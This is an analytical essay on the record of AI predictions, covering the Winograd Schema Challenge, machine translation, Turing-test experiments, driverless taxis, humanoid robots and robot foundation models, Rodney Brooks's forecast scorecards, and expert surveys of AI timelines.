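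No program did much better than chance at the Winograd Schema Challenge contest in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2019 a program first trained on large amounts of text correctly answered 72.5% of a standard set of 273 questions. By November another program had reached 90.1%.

Some of the test's creators helped write that history, and they don't think the programs had acquired common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one kind of sentence and no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. They also found it surprisingly difficult to be sure that a sentence required common sense, since a program might get the right answer just from which words tend to occur together.

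A set of 273 questions can't stand in for everything people know, but in 2011 these sentences had seemed far beyond existing technology. Experts had misjudged how hard the task was. Either the networks had picked up some everyday knowledge from text, or understanding the sentences took less of it than experts had thought.

Translation programs still mistranslated words used in their rarer senses. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), Iyer, Chen and Birch tested systems on sentences chosen to be difficult, such as "The horse had a blaze between its eyes." DeepL translated "blaze" into Chinese as a flame, while the language model BLOOMZ correctly translated it as a white stripe. Across five languages, DeepL chose the right meaning 66% of the time and Google Translate 58%. Meta's largest LLaMA model, which wasn't built for translation,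 scored 59% after seeing five examples.

*Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis's running list of errors, includes much easier sentences that ChatGPT and other programs got wrong in March 2023. The list contains only failures, so it can't show how common they were, and all these systems are now several generations old.

In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) tried Bar-Hillel's example, which Bar-Hillel said "no existing or imaginable program" could resolve. Google Translate and DeepL both translated "pen" as the Italian *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. GPT-4 translated it as *penna*, the writing tool. Bar-Hillel meant a playpen, but a toy box would also fit in a sheep pen, and Farrell allows that little John might live on a farm.

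Farrell, a translator, doesn't believe the two successful programs have any idea of size. His trial can't settle that, because a program that always translated "pen" as *recinto* would have done equally well. Reversing the sentence and checking whether the translation changed would be more informative. The example has also been in print since 1960, so it may have appeared in a program's training data. Even so, free websites were sometimes solving a problem that Bar-Hillel had thought no program ever could.

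### Turing's five minutes

Jones and Bergen closely followed Turing's design. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side on a split screen. They ran the experiment separately with undergraduates at their university and with paid online participants. The table compares the results with Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time.

| Program | Judged to be the human | Interrogator right | Within Turing's 70%? |
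|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% | 79% | No |

Both of the stronger models met the figure in Turing's forecast without the persona. The experiment doesn't show when a program first became good enough to meet that figure.

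The result shows much less about intelligence. GPT-4o can answer questions on almost any subject, yet it did no better in the game than ELIZA, which works by matching patterns in what people type. The game therefore can't be measuring knowledge or reasoning. Turing's threshold was also low, since ELIZA came within seven percentage points of it.

Bergen drew a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He says that the programs succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the programs could play the part but were perhaps less able to work out what it required, because somebody else had to write the persona.

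*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises how the experiment was run. Each participant played eight rounds, sometimes as interrogator and sometimes as the human witness. Interrogators became worse at spotting the program with practice, perhaps because they were tired or had little reason to try. The critics' own version has a qualifying quiz and pays a bonus. They also object to the five-minute limit, but that objection is weaker now because programs passed in a replication with fifteen-minute conversations.

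### What is left of the argument

Hand-written programs did arithmetic easily but could barely hold a conversation. Language models had the opposite strengths. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose but usually failed to add two five-digit numbers. In 2024, Centrone and colleagues still described language models as rather poor at genuine reasoning, and their example of a program that did well at advanced mathematics, AlphaProof, combined learning with symbolic methods. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

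Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This fits the suggestion in "AI as Normal Technology" that feedback matters more than whether a task involves reasoning. If the same tasks can be easy for one kind of program and hard for another, no single ranking of tasks by difficulty applies to all machines.

The tacit-skill argument, as a claim about machines in general, has therefore failed for language. It has partly failed for vision. Programs learned to name objects, but the ImageNet results did not test whether they could judge depth, position or hidden surfaces.

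The argument over these predictions can be read as having always been about one method, programming with written rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) turns this reading into a proof that readable rules cannot fully describe a language model. Such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems have always been weaker than language models.

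The proof's conclusion is too strong, because the weakness of the expert systems that people managed to write doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be weaker. Cheng also argues that some skills can't be written down even in principle, because everything in them depends on everything else. When a master butcher cuts up an ox, for example, the best angle of the wrist depends on the force, which depends on the gap between the bones. But engineers routinely write equations for quantities that depend on one another, and Polanyi's formula for riding a bicycle is one such equation. The more modest claim that nobody has managed to write such rules for language or vision is enough to explain why the early programs failed.

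On the other reading, the programs still lack something that their successes obscure. Farrell thinks they have access only to the surrounding words, while people also know the situation. His example is an Italian sentence saying that *Brian di Nazareth* is a film from 1979. GPT-4, DeepL and Google Translate all failed to give the correct English title, *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. He suspects that no language model will ever be large enough to make up for not knowing the situation. But the film's Italian title has been written down, and a program that can search the web could look it up as a translator would.

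Ma and Narayanan make a better case that something is missing. They accept that a program can learn to predict language from text alone, and cite the Turing-test experiment as proof, but they argue that it must also act and observe the result to understand causes. This doesn't require a body, since a program that writes code, runs it and reads the error message already does this on a small scale.

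The first reading fits the record better. Experts had said that examples alone would never teach a machine to recognise objects, and that no imaginable program could tell one meaning of "pen" from another. Learned systems overturned both claims, at least in part. Anyone who thinks machines lack a further ingredient needs to name a task that requires it before machines can do that task. The Winograd test's creators did this, but later had to conclude that their task hadn't required the ingredient. Their experience is also a reason not to treat success on one test as evidence of general ability.

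Neither reading settles how soon machines will match people at skilled movement. Cheng expects learning to succeed there for the same reasons as in language, and points out that the real advances in robotics have come from trial and error and from imitation. But robots have no existing stock of examples like the text used to train language models, so people have to make most of the recordings of touch and force specifically for training.

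## 2007–2026: dated promises for driverless cars and household robots

In *A Robot in Every Home*, published in *Scientific American* in January 2007, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics with the computer business of the mid-1970s. He thought a lack of shared programming tools was holding the industry back. Robot builders usually had to start from scratch, and Microsoft had just written a set of tools to help them. He didn't mention a shortage of examples for robots to learn from. Gates knew that seeing and grasping had turned out much harder than people expected, and that a robot could struggle to tell an open door from a window. But computing power and sensors were getting cheaper, and he could imagine robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives".

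He gave no date for this, and wrote that nobody could say when, "or even if," the industry would take off. The dates in his article came from others. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. The ministry missed its target. The Japanese forecast is harder to judge because the total depends on which machines count as personal robots.

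Gates was right that most household robots would look nothing like people. Rodney Brooks, who built robots without central planning around 1990, says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Gates also pictured an office worker using a PC to check on robots that were folding the laundry and caring for a bedridden mother. Few homes have robots like these, although Moravec expected robots to do household chores by 2010.

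### From a desert race to paid rides

Some of Gates's best evidence of progress came from two races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. In 2004 the best vehicle broke down after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished, and the winner averaged 19.1 miles an hour. About ten years later, companies were promising to carry passengers through cities in driverless cars.

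Most of them meant what engineers call level 4. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, though it may work only in certain areas and weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

| Forecaster | Year | Promise | Due date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
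| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in large-scale taxi service | 2021 | Missed |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Missed; GM disbanded its taxi company, Cruise, in 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018 | Up to a million trips a day | 2020 | Missed; about 71,000 a day in September 2026 |
| Musk | 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed; about two dozen in August 2026 |
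| Musk | July 2025 | Customers' cars drive unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed; Tesla now says the second quarter of 2027 |
| Musk | October 2025 | 500 taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Missed; he cut the target in November |
| Waymo | 2025 | Five more US cities, making ten | End of 2026 | Exceeded; 15 by September 2026 |

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true, even late. He may well have collected the boldest ones, so the chart can't show how often executives are wrong in general. But these companies had working prototypes, and the desert race shows that a prototype is little help in predicting when a product will be ready. Vehicles finished the course in 2005, and two decades later driverless taxis were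 still new to most American cities.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Lautier reports in *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter* that it had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in September 2026 and gave 500,000 paid rides a week. Two years earlier, it operated in three cities and gave 50,000 rides a week. Its latest openings include Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

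Official data from California support these figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each ride. Brooks notes that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that it got into trouble over an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July.

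Tesla has both delayed and narrowed its promises. In July 2025 Musk told investors that customers would be able to use their cars without supervising them in some areas by the end of the year. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that fifteen months later the company set a new date, the second quarter of 2027. Under the new plan, owners will be able to lend their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and the cars will drive unsupervised only in the districts the network serves.

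Tesla's network had only about two dozen cars in August, according to Lambert's *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (2026). In September Tesla began giving rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The US road-safety regulator then began investigating how Tesla had certified the car, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). Teslarati, a site that follows the company closely, reported in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) that rides reached Dallas on 19 November.

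Tesla says that by the end of September its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervising driver. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) adds that the taxis mostly use slow roads and that every one in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver.

### The people who help the cars

Whether Waymo has delivered what companies promised depends on what counts as driverless. Nobody sits behind the wheel, but Brooks describes "three separate crews of humans" who help the cars. Customer agents deal with problems passengers report. Remote staff look at the car's camera images and give it instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers shut doors passengers have left open, for around $20 each time. The companies don't say how often their cars ask for help. Brooks writes that people believe it is every few miles, but he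 gives no source.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and stationary Waymo cars blocked busy junctions. In an explanation quoted by Brooks, Waymo said its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for "a confirmation check". The cars got through more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday, but the requests came so close together that staff fell behind. Waymo called the checks a precaution from its early deployment and said it was updating the cars to act "more decisively" in a power cut.

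Brooks thinks the incident shows that the cars need a lot of human help and that Waymo had too few people on duty. The two accounts differ on how much this help matters, but remote staff don't steer the cars in either. Brooks accepts that their advice is different from a driver grabbing the wheel.

In a hypothetical fleet where each car asks for help every twenty minutes and each answer takes twenty seconds, one person can look after up to 60 cars. If a power cut makes every car ask once a minute, the same person can look after only three. A company that staffs for normal days will save most of its drivers' wages, but its cars will get stuck when something affects all of them at once.

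Brooks also describes a Waymo that met a delivery truck on the steep street outside his house. The truck had a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and the car seemed about to squeeze past it. He walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more before turning round and leaving. He inferred that it had finally called a person. He says a human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill.

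Waymo has arguably met the promise of a taxi with nobody at the wheel, though years late and in a limited number of cities. No one has built a taxi service that never needs a person's judgement.

### Humanoid robots

Companies began making similar promises about humanoid robots in the 2020s, so fewer of the deadlines have passed. When Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021, a dancer in a costume stood in for it. He promised a prototype for the following year, and Tesla showed one. In January 2025 he said he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year and have them doing useful things by December. Two months later Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes chips for training robots, said humanoids were less than five years from wide use in factories.

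Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households, about 13 million homes, by 2030. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks adds that investors had asked him why his company bothered with wheels when humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years, which would be by 2027.

At the start of 2026, Brooks wrote that humanoids could do none of the jobs their makers had promised. He quoted an executive at one of those makers, Agility Robotics, who had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company was still trying to work out how to build a humanoid "that does useful work".

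Some humanoids have worked in factory trials. Figure, a Californian company, said in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. Loading similar parts all day is real work, but it is a closed task, so the trial is little evidence of how well the robots would do housework.

Videos of humanoids can be misleading because the viewer can't tell how much help the robot had. Brooks says that when robots dance or turn somersaults, they are performing moves practised for the exact floors and walls around them. Towels or sheets of cardboard scattered on the floor would be a hazard to them, though not to a child.

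In other demonstrations, a person controls the robot remotely. Brooks writes that this is true of every in-person demonstration of a humanoid handling objects, and that companies also plan to use remote operators for household robots. 1X, which began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, told buyers that an employee could guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Such a robot may be useful, and the recordings may help train later ones, but it isn't evidence that a machine can do housework on its own.

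In Brooks's account, the robot with the longest record of unsupervised work came from his former company, Rethink Robotics, which sold factories thousands of robots with arms but no legs. That robot, which worked in Oregon, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous operation, when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

### How a robot foundation model works

A household robot is harder to program than a factory arm that does one job, because nobody can program it for every kitchen. Developers hope to solve this problem with robot foundation models. These are neural networks trained on images, language and robot movements, and they turn camera input and an instruction into motor commands. One of the best known is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025.

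Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MobiAgent*, describe how they use it. A vision-language model *V*, similar to the networks behind chatbots, takes an instruction *ℓ*, such as "pick the red can", and the current camera images *o*. It turns them into a long list of numbers. A smaller network *A*, called an action expert, turns that list into a short series of movements:

movements = *A*(*V*(*ℓ*, *o*))

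The robot carries out the series, looks again and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the can, and people reached round it on the left in half the training examples and on the right in the other half. If the action expert learned the average of these movements, it would move the gripper straight into the bottle. π0.5 avoids this with a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a movement like those in the examples. Different random numbers can lead to different paths.

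For a single number, the process might start at −2 centimetres. If the network gives a direction of +6 and the program takes ten steps of 0.6 centimetres each, the result is a movement of 4 centimetres. In practice the network works out a new direction at every step, for all the joints at once.

People usually provide the training examples. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says an operator either moves one robot while a second robot copies it or uses a virtual-reality headset, and records a task of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times. The network then learns to imitate the recordings.

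Holson says the recordings leave out information because the operator usually can't feel how hard the robot's wrist is pushing, can't do much with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and has no sense of touch through them. He guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but not for threading a needle.

### Unfamiliar rooms

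In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot run by its π0.5 model putting dishes in a sink and tidying bedrooms in homes that weren't in the model's training data. The company said that the model often made mistakes. This was an advance on robots that worked only in the laboratory where they had learned, but the company was testing its own product.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) gave π0.5 and four other models a harder test in October 2026. The test used a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper in 1,009 indoor scenes, and none of the models had been trained on the tasks. The table gives the best result for each task.

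| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object hidden under others | 14.0% |
| Pick up an object from inside a closed container, such as a drawer | 0% |
| Pack objects surrounded by clutter | 12.1% |
| Pack objects hidden under others | 14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 26.6% |
| Stack two to four blocks in order of size | 0.2% |
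| Lift whichever of two mugs has a ball under it | 0.3% |

All the tasks were possible, since Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a planning program with full information about the room could solve. The models succeeded less than half as often when five or more other objects stood near the target as when there were none. In a sample of 200 scenes, reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop. As one would expect from Moravec's argument, these robots often failed at something people do without thinking.

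The last result in the table, a score of 0.3%, provides little evidence about the models' memory. The robot sees the ball before the mugs fall and cover it, so a robot that forgot everything and lifted a mug at random would still succeed about half the time. The much lower score suggests that the models rarely managed to lift either mug, although Guru and colleagues blame their inability to use what they saw earlier.

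The results also show some progress. In the first task, Physical Intelligence's original model, π0, succeeded 2.8% of the time, and π0.5, released about six months later, succeeded 14.1% of the time. A more traditional system, in which a program plans each movement explicitly, did nearly twice as well as the best of the five models, though clutter hurt it too. All five models had their final training on the same collection of recordings, which contained few scenes like these. Guru and colleagues suspect this is why such different models failed in similar ways.

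Liu and colleagues had more success by combining π0.5 with other programs. One breaks a job into steps, and another checks the camera images after each attempt. In one run the robot dropped a can beside the bin. The checking program detected the mistake, and the robot picked up the can and threw it away. In four simulated household tasks the system succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a system that won a 2025 competition using a separate model for each task.

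The robot also learned from recordings of its own work. Programs cut the recordings into clips, kept the good ones and used them for more training. On a real robot, in four tasks that included throwing away a bottle and pouring particles into a cup, the success rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5%. In a separate simulated test, it rose from 7.5% to 27.5% after three rounds of practice, then stayed at about that level for three more rounds.

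### Can robots learn touch from video?

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data, because video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. Figure has said it will teach its humanoids new skills from videos of people, and *eWeek* reported in 2025 that Tesla was having workers record chores with head-mounted and backpack cameras.

His evidence includes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other nerves sense vibration, stretching and the force in the muscles.

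He also argues that deep learning's successes with speech, images and text, which others cite against his view, built on technology that already captured and transmitted what people need in order to hear, see or read. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound make speech intelligible. No comparable technology exists for touch, so nobody knows quite what to record.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws from it. The woman did light the match, so a person can manage a delicate task without feeling in the fingertips, though slowly. She could still sense forces elsewhere in her hand and arm, and she had learned to handle small objects with normal fingers. A robot trained only on video would have neither advantage. Brooks has shown that touch makes people much faster and surer, but not that every useful household task requires it, and folding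 towels apparently does not.

Engineers can also record touch. Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds a robot hand alongside a person's own. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving theirs, and sensors record what the robot touches. If such devices become cheap, his complaint about the data will be much weaker, but he also doubts that current methods learn the right thing from it. People seem to follow a plan and adjust it by feel, while most robots learn to go straight from what they sense to the next movement.

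Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about the quantity of data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025 he described a "100,000-year" gap between the text that language models learn from and the data available to train robots. The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read a language model's training text. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion word fragments, or some 11 trillion words, which would take about 87,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

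An hour of reading and an hour of robot movement aren't equivalent, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the problem. It does suggest that companies might solve it by putting many robots to work. Ten thousand robots working sixteen hours a day would take fifteen years to record 100,000 years of experience, while a million robots would take about two months. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work.

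Developers also agree that robots need more data, but they expect to get it sooner. Figure argues that a humanoid can learn from ordinary videos because its body resembles a person's. Simulation can produce huge numbers of practice scenes, and Liu and colleagues' robot made its own training examples. None of these methods has yet supplied enough useful data. A simulation is only as accurate as its model of friction and contact, and a robot that succeeds a third of the time records mostly failures.

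In Guru and colleagues' cluttered scenes, the models mostly failed by reaching for the wrong object, before touch could matter. More pictures and better vision might fix that. If they do, success rates could rise quickly for a while and then stall on tasks that depend on touch. In that case, both Brooks and the developers would have been partly right.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the forecast very hard to disprove. It would be easier to test if it specified how quickly and reliably a robot on sale in 2036 would do particular tasks, such as buttoning a shirt or lighting a match.

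### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has a longer record than most critics. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and for a few he also gave a year by which it would have happened.

In January 2026 he judged that his forecasts had "held up pretty well", though they had been a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work already published. He counts language models as a success for that forecast, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He had been too optimistic in expecting conversational programs with long-term memory to be in use by 2025. He had also hoped that a laboratory would by then have shown a robot carrying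 a parcel from a van into a house.

In mid-2026 he graded seven more forecasts, some of them eighteen months early. He marked all five about cars and robots correct, including one that no robot able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help would be in use before 2028. He also wrote that he had been "way too optimistic" about the research such a robot needs. The forecast can still be correct because "no earlier than 2028" holds even if the robot arrives in 2060 or never. A forecast worded this way fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date, so choosing a later date makes it less likely to fail.

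This kind of forecast can fail only if progress is faster than expected, and Brooks is reluctant to admit the clearest failure. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in an area of a major city would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he thought Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that, but he didn't mark himself wrong, because people were helping the cars remotely and the choice of stopping places was more limited than with a human driver.

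Yet in mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote help when grading another forecast, that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. If those services count there, they should also count for the 2032 forecast, whose date then looks about eight years too late.

He may also have graded the 50-city forecast too soon. He reasoned that Waymo would operate in ten cities at the end of 2026 and would need five times as many a year later. It was in 15 by September. Adding 35 more by the end of 2027 is still unlikely, but less far-fetched than he assumed. In January he had also called Tesla "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. The Cybercab was carrying passengers eight months later, though he could reply that a small fleet under investigation isn't a realistic deployment.

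Brooks isn't a neutral judge, because his current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors' money. In the mid-2026 scorecard, he contrasts Waymo's crews of helpers with his own robots, which he says "just work". He could still be right about humanoids, and he may have chosen wheels because of what he learned from building humanoids since 1992. He has left the wording and dates of his 2018 forecasts unchanged, so anyone who disagrees with his marks can grade the forecasts themselves.

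## 2016–2026: forecasts that were too slow, and what the record implies now

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would arrive later than they did, and AI researchers have made many similar mistakes since 2016. A series of surveys recorded when these researchers expected machines to manage particular tasks, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

### Thirty-two milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted in 2016, 352 replied. The questions covered human-level machines and when each of 32 narrower milestones would become feasible. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander checked which of those milestones machines had reached. Each forecast year in the table is 2016 plus the survey's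 median wait.

| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
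| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 2025 |

Machines wrote essays and simple programs about three years sooner than the median forecast. The laundry and LEGO milestones are both overdue, and no robot seems to have met either by October 2026. Moravec would have expected that contrast, but Angry Birds doesn't fit it, because players only have to aim a catapult on a screen.

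The largest known error concerns the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. The researchers thought machines would need about 34 years, until about 2050, to match its best entrants. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The forecast was far too late, although a strict judge might choose a date after November 2025 because the questions had been public for almost a year and DeepSeek was reporting on its own model.

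Alexander judged the 2016 researchers' forecasts "just right" because, by his count, they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. That count depends on which of their answers he used. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year when the chance of reaching a milestone would be 50%, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. The two formats should agree, but they didn't. For sorting images into new categories, the first gave 2020 and the second gave 2026. Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Alexander seems to have used only the first, which is probably why he lists the forecast for good essays as 2023, the right year, while the published table implies 2026.

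### The same questions in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Grace's team asked the same questions of a largely new group of about 740 researchers, whose forecasts were much worse. They expected a machine to play poker at championship level by 2027, although the program Pluribus had already done so in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

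Alexander counted nine milestones that machines reached before the expected date and none that they reached on time or late. The absence of late ones means little, because the earliest date the 2022 group had given for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late in 2023. It is more telling that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. With 32 milestones, well-judged forecasts would produce about three that early.

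He explains this by saying that people choose a wait that sounds right for the kind of problem, whatever the year. Somebody who thinks "hard, but people are working on it" may say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. If the machine arrives in 2023, the first forecast was one year too early and the second five years too late. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years, as it would if people always gave the same wait. So the joke about twenty years seems to describe a real habit, which can make forecasts too late as well as too early.

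The 2022 researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which machines would manage the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected machines to manage Angry Birds first.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters have done better over a single year. The research organisation Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

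| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
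| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks and too cautious on two others. Their biggest error was underestimating the three companies' revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

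The respondents were enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents with later dates had predicted the benchmarks about as well, if anything slightly better, so success with the benchmarks is little evidence for the 2030 date. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about human-level machines if only one thinks the scores measure progress towards such machines.

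For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 to forecast AI progress on software work. The forecasts used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined by how long the tasks take skilled people. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours at a success rate of 80%, and the panel's experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This was most of the growth the experts had expected over eight months.

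### The dates people give now

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in 2023 and in December 2024. The latest results came out in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. All four surveys asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and separately when machines could do every occupation. Each date is the one by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening.

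| Survey | Every task | Horizon | Every occupation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

In eight years, the wait that researchers forecast for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers naming earlier dates. If the wait never changed, as the joke has it, it would still be 45 years. The latest figure resembles the old twenty-year forecast only because the survey was taken while the wait was shrinking.

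AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) points out that almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so new wording can't explain much of the fall. The mix of people changed, though, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences and the latest one drew on six conferences and journals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only about 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks it heard from too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

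The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different machine, one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

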